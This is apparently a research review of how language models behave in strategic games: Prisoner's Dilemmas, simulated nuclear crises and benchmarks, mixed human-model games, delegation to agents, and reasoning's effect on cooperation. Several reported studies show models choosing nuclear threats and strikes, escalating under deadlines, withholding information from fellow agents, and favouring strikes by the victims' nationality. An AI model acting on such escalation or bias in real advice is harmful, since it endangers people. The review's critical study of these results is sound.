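| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Announcing the end had the largest effect, and the models often used backward induction to justify their attacks. Only one of the 80 wars in this version began as late as the tenth period.

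Adding a third agent raised the war rate partly because peace then required three agents to hold back instead of two. If each model's agents had attacked independently and as readily as in the basic version, the war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. Most of the increase beyond that came from Claude Sonnet.

The next table separates one-sided from mutual attacks in the versions with two agents.

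| Outcome, out of 80 games | Basic version | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 28 | 0 | 46 |
| One agent attacks | 25 | 28 | 27 |
| Both attack | 27 | 52 | 7 |

A war is mutually destructive only when both sides attack. A lone attacker gets its best outcome, so a one-sided war is exploitation. The rate of mutual destruction was 34% in the basic version, about half the war rate. It was 65% with a known end and 9% with messages.

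The three-agent version is harder to classify because the ranking doesn't clearly cover two agents attacking a third. One agent attacked in 14 of the 80 games, two in 18 and all three in 33. If the two attackers get the payoff for mutual attack, all three agents are worse off than in peace, and the games with two or three attackers, 51 in total, were mutually destructive.

Messages cut mutual attacks by three quarters but left one-sided attacks almost unchanged. Chupilkin concludes that communication is especially effective against mutual first strikes. But the share of agents who attacked fell by about half, from 49% to 26%. If agents chose independently, this drop alone would cut mutual attacks to about a quarter of their earlier rate. One-sided attacks would fall much less, because some mutual attacks would become one-sided.

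The content of the messages probably contributed little to the fall in wars. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and by then nearly all the wars had started. In the first period, 33 games with messages ended in war, compared with 51 in the basic version, so agents were already attacking less before they had read any messages. Knowing that the other agent would see their messages may have been enough to make them attack less.

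GPT-5 used the messages inventively. In one game it proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would rule out surprise attacks. But it openly argued for attacking in nearly half of its messages.

Chupilkin also sorted the reasons the models wrote down before each choice. In the basic version, 51% of entries were about cooperating while the end of the game was unknown, and 28% were about the need for precaution. A game that stayed peaceful for ten periods produced 20 entries, compared with two for a game with an immediate attack. Peaceful games therefore supplied about 84% of the entries, and Claude Sonnet alone supplied about 60%, so the percentages mostly describe agents that did not attack.

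### A nuclear crisis with thirty options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models far more than two options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

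The actions form an escalation ladder, a scale of increasingly forceful steps. The strategist Herman Kahn made such ladders famous in the 1960s. The models received a description of each step but not its number.

| Value | Number of steps | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | from complete surrender to symbolic concessions |
| 0 | 1 | returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
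| 3 to 100 | 11 | from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | nuclear alerts, a test explosion, threats against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | threats to destroy cities, a final warning |
| 1000 | 1 | nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use (limited strikes with battlefield weapons) in 95% of games and threats of all-out nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% figure is an upper limit because it counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950. In three cases, a player made such a threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

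The 95% is also a share of whole games, and a single action is enough for a game to count. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose an action at 450 or above in more than 11% of its turns. The two figures are compatible because the games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two players together. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of reaching 450, 96% of games of that length would include at least one such choice.

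The models rarely chose all-out war. Claude threatened it in 64% of its games but never started it. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, because the program sometimes replaced a player's action with a more forceful one.

Nuclear force rarely made the other side back down. After an action at 450 or above, opponents reduced their level of force in 14% or 18% of cases (Payne gives both figures).

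### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often in the twelve games that had a deadline. Without a deadline, its median highest step was 175, moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With one, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight. Claude's median stayed at about 850, but it won all six of its games against other models without a deadline and two of six with one.

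In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win the rights to a mineral deposit, and the other side would get nothing. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne argues that a model can therefore look safe in one setting and become dangerous when time is short. But he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. In two of the four stories with deadlines, the player's country faced annihilation or the overthrow of its government. One story included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered".

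Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 had de-escalated in the story about an imminent strike when the program did not enforce the deadline. This supports his explanation, but none of the nine open-ended games he lists used that story. Running each story with and without a deadline would test the explanation more cleanly.

### Can both sides lose?

The tournament is a poor measure of mutual destruction because every game had a winner. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher step, with limits on how much a threat alone could gain. A side won as soon as it led by five points, or by being ahead when the game ended. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so no division of territory could be worse for both.

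In the program, fighting wears down both sides' forces, and the game ends in mutual destruction if both choose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. This never happened in the 21 games. A leader could lose most of an army in more limited nuclear exchanges and still win on territory.

The models' goal is also unclear. Payne assumes it is the security of the state, with territory as a possible stand-in, but says the code does not make this explicit. A model had strong reasons to avoid nuclear war if it took the descriptions seriously, but to escalate further than its opponent if it was trying to win the game. In another deadline game, GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric", which suggests that it was trying to win.

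When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Payne attributes the stalemate to mutual passivity, and he calls the model's restraint in open-ended games "pathologically passive". If the payoffs had included deaths in a nuclear war, this could have been among the best results in the tournament.

Payne found that the models never made a concession, which would have meant choosing one of the eight steps below zero, even when they were losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that models may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. But the scoring also gave a player who wanted to win little reason to choose a lower step, because doing so gave up territory. The models did return their forces to their starting positions 45 times, in 6.9% of their choices, and many people would call that accommodation.

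### Criticism and replies

The LessWrong post focuses on the accidents. When a player chose a step of 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of moving the action up by one to three steps. It raised actions this way 46 times and never lowered one. In the two games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen 950 and 725 before accidents raised its actions to 1000. The post objects that Payne nonetheless describes GPT as willing to reach 1000, and that his totals for each action include the accidents.

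Payne states in his paper that both wars were accidental, and he takes GPT-5.2's choice to stop short as a sign of real restraint. The post is still right that an accident is not evidence of willingness. The simplest remedy would be to report the actions the models chose separately from those the program carried out.

Payne also anticipates the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models to act out a familiar script. He replies that some historical context is useful, that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently under the same descriptions. These differences show that the setting didn't fully determine the models' behavior. But all 21 games used the same setting and scoring rule, so the results don't show how much nuclear use there would have been if either were changed.

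A game's rules can strongly affect such a figure. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game in which two models compete for victory, all 18 matches under the early rules ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers changed the rules that had made conquest by conventional forces harder, 28 of 36 matches (78%) ended in a nuclear victory, and only one ended in peace.

Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a model that also acts as referee can add to the escalation in open-ended wargames, where a model's text decides both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Payne's fixed rules avoid this problem.

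Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept that such games reveal something about models but deny that they reveal how people would behave. They find the escalation unsurprising because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini behaved so differently, since all three presumably learned from much of the same writing.

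In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation.

### One decision at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models without an opponent. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each prompt to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

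In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), and almost all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

A nuclear threat is not in itself mutually destructive, since it might prevent a war or provoke one. The benchmark can't show which would happen because nobody responds to the threat. It measures how readily a model recommends escalation, whereas the results of Chupilkin's and Payne's games also depend on what the other side does.

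The same model often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Answers can vary this much without being close to random, since a model that gave its usual answer 84% of the time would give it in all five runs only 42% of the time. More worryingly, for 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

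The rate of nuclear choices varied more with the country a model advised than with sentences added to describe the threat. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at risk and a large nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because some governments do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

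That defence doesn't apply to the informal test in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). A model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians on its own side but kill 1,000 on the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the other side's civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same company, did not show this pattern.

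A small chance of a nuclear strike in each decision adds up over a long game, which could explain part of the gap between the benchmark's low rate of nuclear use and Payne's 95%. If 2% of choices were nuclear strikes, and the choices were independent, 47% of games with 31 choices would include at least one strike. Payne's inclusion of threats, the accidents in his games and a scoring rule that favours the higher step could account for much of the rest of the gap.

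The fixed options may also have kept models from showing some restraint. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics, the alternatives that models proposed typically combined the listed options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### Comparisons with people

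The early studies of models in wargames are now mostly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented countries and scored how escalatory their actions were. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so the scores don't show whether people would have escalated less.

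Another 2024 experiment compared teams of national-security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. One version of the study reports 107 experts and another reports 214. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. According to Payne, the models also failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. As Jensen and colleagues note, the game had no nuclear options, so it can't provide a human baseline for nuclear use.

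Newer studies still don't compare models with people facing the same scenarios. Payne compares his models with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But his game rewards the player who chooses the higher step on an escalation ladder, and real leaders don't win that way. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios and recommend collecting some from experts.

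*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, comes closer to comparing models with people. In its simulations, models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional war, not when their country was about to collapse. The author reports similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. This suggests that models and people use nuclear weapons in similar circumstances, but it doesn't show that they use them equally often.

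In a 2026 exercise on defending the Arctic, a model played Russia against human players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) concludes that the model put real pressure on the players but could be too rational, giving too little weight to leaders' psychology and political turmoil. If so, a model might miss some of the ways human leaders start wars unintentionally, even if it is more likely to escalate on purpose.

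## People and language models in the same game

Most experiments on mutual defection pair people with people or models with models. If people cooperate in 37% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and a model cooperates in 70%, independent choices at those rates would produce mutual cooperation 26% of the time and mutual defection 19% of the time. But people may cooperate at a different rate when they play against the model, because their choices depend on what they expect it to do. The model may also play differently against a person.

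Suppose Ann plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a model for 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. She would give up 3 points to avoid the guilt of exploiting a cooperator, so defecting against one is worth 2 to her instead of 5, which gives her the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. If she expects the model to cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so she cooperates if p is above one half. The table shows the results with a model that cooperates 70% or 5% of the time, in points that leave out her guilt.

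| Model cooperates | Ann expects | Both cooperate | Both defect | One exploits the other | Ann's points | Model's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | cooperation | 70% | 0% | 30% (model exploits Ann) | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 70% | defection | 0% | 30% | 70% (Ann exploits model) | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 5% | cooperation | 5% | 0% | 95% (model exploits Ann) | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 5% | defection | 0% | 95% | 5% (Ann exploits model) | 1.2 | 0.95 |

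If Ann's expectations are accurate, she and the first model never both defect, but she and the second both defect in 95% of games. If she wrongly distrusts the first model, they both defect in 30% of games.

Her choice also depends on how guilty she would feel. If exploiting a machine bothers her only half as much as exploiting a person, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3.5 to her, and she does better by defecting whatever she expects the machine to do. A low rate of cooperation with models could therefore mean that people distrust them or don't mind exploiting them.

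### What people expect of a model

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) used a guessing game to study expectations. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, shared if players tie. Someone who expects the others to choose 50 should choose a lower number, but the others may reason the same way, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

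The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average when playing against two other students and 23 when playing against ChatGPT and Claude. Three students chose 0 against people, and 11 chose 0 against the models. Of those 11, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

The students were wrong about GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a player they wrongly trusted would have given them the lowest payoff.

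Some of the shift may come from practice, since the students always played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the three-player game came first, the gap between the averages fell from 6 points to 4, which could easily be chance. The prize was £3 whatever the players chose, so the game measures what students expected of the models but not whether students would cooperate with them.

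### Exploiting a cooperative machine

The best evidence on guilt comes from *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), which compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each participant played one game against a person or an "AI". Americans received 50 cents plus up to $2 depending on the result, and Japanese participants received similar amounts in yen.

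| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Shared in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

In this trust game, the second player chooses after seeing that the first player has cooperated. Sharing gives both players 70 points, while refusing gives the second player 100 and the first player nothing. Expectations about the first player's choice can't explain a refusal, because the second player already knows it. Americans were less than half as likely to share with the AI as with a person.

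Their guilt ratings fit this behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited the AI averaged 0.7, compared with 2.5 for the Japanese. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not think exploitation can hurt a machine.

They also conclude that this readiness to exploit machines is absent in Japan, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Japanese participants shared with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with people, a gap that could be due to chance but could also reflect a modest real difference. The data do support the weaker claim that the effect is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

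The AI in these games was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same role, not a language model. The experiments took place in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 in a later experiment, reported in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The students met a new partner in every round and exchanged messages before choosing. They earned 63 yuan on average, and part of that depended on their scores.

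The researchers gave GPT-4 one of three personas. The cooperative persona always cooperated, but students who knew they were playing a machine still cooperated with it about half a standard deviation less than other students did with people. With the selfish persona, the gap was about a full standard deviation. Only the "fair" persona, which valued equal outcomes but put its own outcome slightly first, got about as much cooperation as people did.

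The fair persona mostly cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest that this helped, because people are also willing to cooperate only up to a point. But the personas may have differed in other ways, such as how they wrote their messages, and the researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations. A direct test would vary only how often the same persona broke its promises.

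The main results were the same among students who knew only that their partners might be machines. This suggests that the students responded at least partly to the agents' behavior, not just to the label "machine".

### Changing only the label

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, isolated the effect of an opponent's label by giving the same opponent three different labels. Thirty people each played three Prisoner's Dilemmas of 50 rounds. They were told they were playing against a person, a language model and a program with fixed rules, but GPT-4 Turbo made the choices in all three games. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and participants' pay was proportional to their total score.

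They cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed person and about 48% of the time with each of the supposed machines. The sample is too small to estimate the size of this effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in cooperation between the "person" and the "language model" runs from less than 1 percentage point to about 12.

The gap may also overstate how much the label changed people's attitudes. GPT-4 Turbo saw the results of earlier rounds, so a participant who started with slightly less trust may have provoked it to defect more and then reacted to those defections.

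The separate results for men and women are even weaker evidence, because each group had 15 people. Jiang and colleagues attribute the overall gap mainly to men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the "person", 51% with the "language model" and 42% with the "rule-based" program. But the overall averages imply that women also cooperated about 5 percentage points less with the "language model" than with the "person". Men and women differed more clearly with the "rule-based" program, with which women cooperated 53% of the time.

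### Repeated games with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found that people can expect a lot of cooperation from GPT-5.2 in repeated games, even though it defects almost every time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without a story. They had 234 people in Britain each play seven games, with an 80% chance after each round that the game would continue. T, R, P and S were 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, with each point worth 8 pence, and participants were paid for one game chosen at random. They earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for taking part.

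| Partner | Chat | People | Both cooperate, all games | First three games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 54 | 45% | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each game | 72 | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each round | 54 | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Person | before each round | 54 | 69% | 65% | 70% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while only 50% to 65% of people did. Mutual cooperation became more common in later games, as we would expect if people were learning that they could trust the model. People cooperated in 49% of all rounds without chat, close to the 53.6% that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report for people playing each other in games where, as here, cooperation is not too risky. This comparison is rough, but it is the only one available because Anwar and Georgalos did not run their own no-chat games between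 people.

A single conversation before each game raised mutual cooperation by 36 percentage points. With chat before every round, mutual cooperation was 14 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with another person. But mutual cooperation depends on both players, and GPT-5.2 cooperated very reliably. People's own cooperation was only about 8 points higher with GPT-5.2, and by the last three games that difference was no longer statistically clear.

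Both comparisons are weakened by the fact that the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the pairs of people played in Birmingham. The effect of chat is probably too large to be explained by differences between the students in the two cities, but those differences might explain the smaller effect of the partner.

When cooperation between a person and GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat and in 82% to 95% with it. The model then did more to prolong the conflict. Without chat, it punished nearly every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it kept punishing until the game ended. People were much more forgiving. An overall defection rate would not distinguish starting a conflict from prolonging it.

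These results are compatible with the evidence that people exploit machines. An American who refused to share in the trust game never played with the AI again, whereas someone who exploited GPT-5.2 could expect it to defect in the next round. Chat alone doesn't seem to make people cooperate, since the Chinese students exchanged messages with GPT-4 too and often broke their promises to it. But in the chats with GPT-5.2, people and the model followed through on offers of conditional cooperation in 94% to 98% of the cases that researchers could check.

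### Letting a program choose

People can also play through agents that they choose or program. This might help a group because someone who commits to a plan in advance can't abandon it in anger when others give too little, but they also can't correct the plan if it goes wrong.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested delegation in groups of six that faced a 90% risk of losing their remaining money if they missed a shared target. The agents followed simple rules and were not language models. For example, one agent gave 2 units every round, and another gave more when the others had given less.

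| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents that people picked from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that people programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

The apparent benefit of delegation is uncertain because there were so few groups. Agents reached the target in 20 of 23 groups, and people did in 8 of 12. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

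A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target (84%), compared with 42 of the 71 that used programmed agents (59%). The difference came mainly from groups whose members could give any whole number from 0 to 4 in each round. Among these groups, 91% of those without agents succeeded, compared with about half of those with agents. When members could give only 0, 2 or 4, success rates did not clearly differ.

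People who delegated to agents contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves, and their groups gave at least as much on average, so selfishness does not explain why groups with agents failed. Their totals varied widely. Some groups gave far more than needed, while others fell short and risked losing the rest of their money as well as their contributions. People who played for themselves could adjust their contributions as the total approached 80.

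Terrucha and colleagues then let the groups play again, which the groups hadn't been told to expect. People whose agents had failed increased their contributions, while groups that had failed without agents tended to give less than groups that had succeeded. Delegation may therefore help people keep trying after a failure, even if it makes them less likely to succeed at first. The two studies also differ in group size, risk and the choices available, so it isn't clear which of these explains their conflicting results.

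The 2022 experiment also shows that results from people and agents playing separately can predict little about how mixed groups will do. The researchers took the three programmed agents in each mixed group from agent-only groups that had all reached the target. Only 11 of the 16 mixed groups succeeded, about the same share as among people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

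## What defection shows about self-interest

By the usual average, people defect in about 63% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Several recent models defect in nearly all of them when they see only the payoffs. It is tempting to conclude that these models are more self-interested than people, but the conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The model understood the game.
2. It would have made the same choice if the researcher had described the game in different but equivalent words.
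3. It defected because of the payoffs, and not out of habit or because someone had given it a goal.
4. The people in the comparison played a similar game under similar conditions.

If any of these assumptions is false, the difference in defection rates may have another cause. Similarly, a tourist who drives on the wrong side of the road can cause a crash without trying to win a game of Chicken.

### An AI development race

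Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested whether a model understood a game before they interpreted its choices. In their game, two AI companies race each other. In each round, both choose "safe" or "unsafe" development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Each round also earns a company points:

| | Other company is safe | Other company is unsafe |
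|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front then wins 100 points, or the two companies split them if they are level. But a company that wins or ties may lose everything it has earned. The probability is the share of rounds in which it was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind keeps its points from the rounds.

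Within a round, unsafe development is dominant, like defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a single round is not a social dilemma, because two unsafe companies get 2 points each and two safe ones get only 1. Over a whole race, two companies that are always safe expect 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize. Two that are always unsafe expect 18 points from the rounds and the same 50 from the prize, but they may lose all of it.

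| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

If both companies always play unsafe, the result is therefore mutually destructive at 60% and 90% risk, but at 10% both end up slightly better off. Even at 90% risk, greed can still be a reason to play unsafe. In a nine-round race against a company that is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, for an expected 99 points.

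To test understanding, Pham and colleagues collected 685 answers to questions about the game from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Working out the final scores | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

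The model could repeat the rules but usually couldn't apply them to a race in progress, so asking a model to repeat the rules is a poor test of whether it understands a game. If the model chose unsafe development, we could not conclude that it had weighed the prize against the risk.

The audit covers only this model, while the comparison with people uses seven others, including Claude Opus 5. Those seven probably understand the race much better, but the audit can't show that.

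### The same game in other words

Pham and colleagues also presented the game through eight stories and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, the choices in six stories differed from those in a plain version by up to 34 percentage points over full races, but they did not differ when Q meant safe. When the researchers replayed saved situations one at a time, so that no choice could affect the next, the largest difference was 17 points. Some of the gap in full races therefore probably came from small differences that grew as the race went on.

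This result is hard to interpret because the model had failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time. The meaning of the letters also alternated between repetitions, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the letters' meaning from the effect of the repetition. But if a choice depends on which letter means "safe", the payoffs alone do not explain it.

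Changing a game's story is a less decisive test of consistency than changing the letters that label its options, because a new story can change things that matter to the player. Claude 4.5 Opus switched from cooperating to defecting when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their dilemmas, but this also removed bystanders whom a player might have cared about, so the two versions may not have been equivalent.

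Models may also play differently when they get help with the arithmetic. In 60 of the races, Pham and colleagues compared the standard prompt with one that included a card showing the correct payoffs and risks for the round. Without the card, 52% of choices were unsafe, compared with 61% with it. The confidence intervals overlap, so this could be chance. If the effect is real, some of the model's apparent caution came from failing to work out what it could gain.

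### Greed, fear or neither

Even a model that understands the game and would defect under any equivalent description might defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma out of either greed or fear. Chicken and the Stag Hunt each remove one of these motives, so a researcher can compare a model's choices in all three games to help tell them apart. The examples in the table come from Cobben and colleagues' stories. All four models often defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

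| In Chicken | In the Stag Hunt | Likely motive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| often goes straight | usually hunts the stag | greed | Qwen3 8B |
| usually swerves | often takes the hare | fear | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| often goes straight | often takes the hare | both | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| usually swerves | usually hunts the stag | neither is enough alone | Gemini 3 Flash |

Gemini 3 Flash may defect only when defection is the dominant choice. The table is a rough guide, because the stories and payoffs also differed between games.

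Going straight in Chicken is evidence of greed, but swerving is weaker evidence that a driver isn't greedy, because a greedy driver who expects the other to go straight will also swerve. Similarly, a fearful hunter in the Stag Hunt will still hunt the stag if they trust their particular partner.

Karpus and colleagues' trust game is a clearer test of greed, because the second player has nothing to fear, already knowing that the first has cooperated.

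Some uncooperative behaviour has neither motive. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. The copies were told to maximise the group's revenue, and asking for or sending a piece carried no penalty. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything the others requested.

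To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. When a program sent every piece that o3 requested, the groups reached 95% of the program's score. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to send the pieces and submit finished tasks, they reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and several other models withheld information even though they gained nothing by withholding it. A small payment for each piece sent improved the results of such models.

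This explanation is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests when its copies made them, and its groups reached 50% of the program's score. The score fell to 17% when requests were automatic, which should have made the task easier. The model may have been willing to answer but unable to handle so many requests.

### Assigned goals and habits

Defection can also come from an instruction, either an order to maximise one's own points or a description of a character to play. In the AI development race, Pham and colleagues described each company's executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a sample of 341 people, by contrast, risk attitude as measured by a paid test had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). A researcher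 who gives a model such a character is therefore mostly measuring how well it follows the description.

The harmony game can reveal defection that comes from habit. In this game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so selfish and generous players should both always cooperate. De Melo and colleagues found that three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o explained one defection by saying that it was probably safer to defect again, since both players had just done so. That would be sensible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it earned the model fewer points than cooperating would have. Three newer models each played 18 games and cooperated in every round.

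Cooperation needs the same test, because a model may cooperate without considering the payoffs or the other player. In one of the four social dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma 3 12B cooperated in at least 99.9% of its choices, however much of the game's history the prompt included. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history and 25% with the longest history. GPT-OSS-20B shows more sign of responding to earlier play, even though Gemma's higher cooperation rate makes it look like the better partner.

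High cooperation doesn't depend simply on a model's size either. *M-CARE* (2026) reports that two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, cooperated in every round of ten matches. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, achieved mutual cooperation in 53% of rounds. These results don't show whether Mistral and EXAONE cooperate conditionally or always.

A researcher can find out by introducing a scripted player that defects, or by using a game in which contributing helps nobody. Several models failed the second kind of test by contributing to the shared pool in the collective-risk game when there was no risk to avert.

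### Does reasoning make models selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* provides the best-known evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation. In a one-shot public goods game for four players, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced its contribution rate by 58%.

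The same paper compares four pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game. The table shows how many trials ended in cooperation.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

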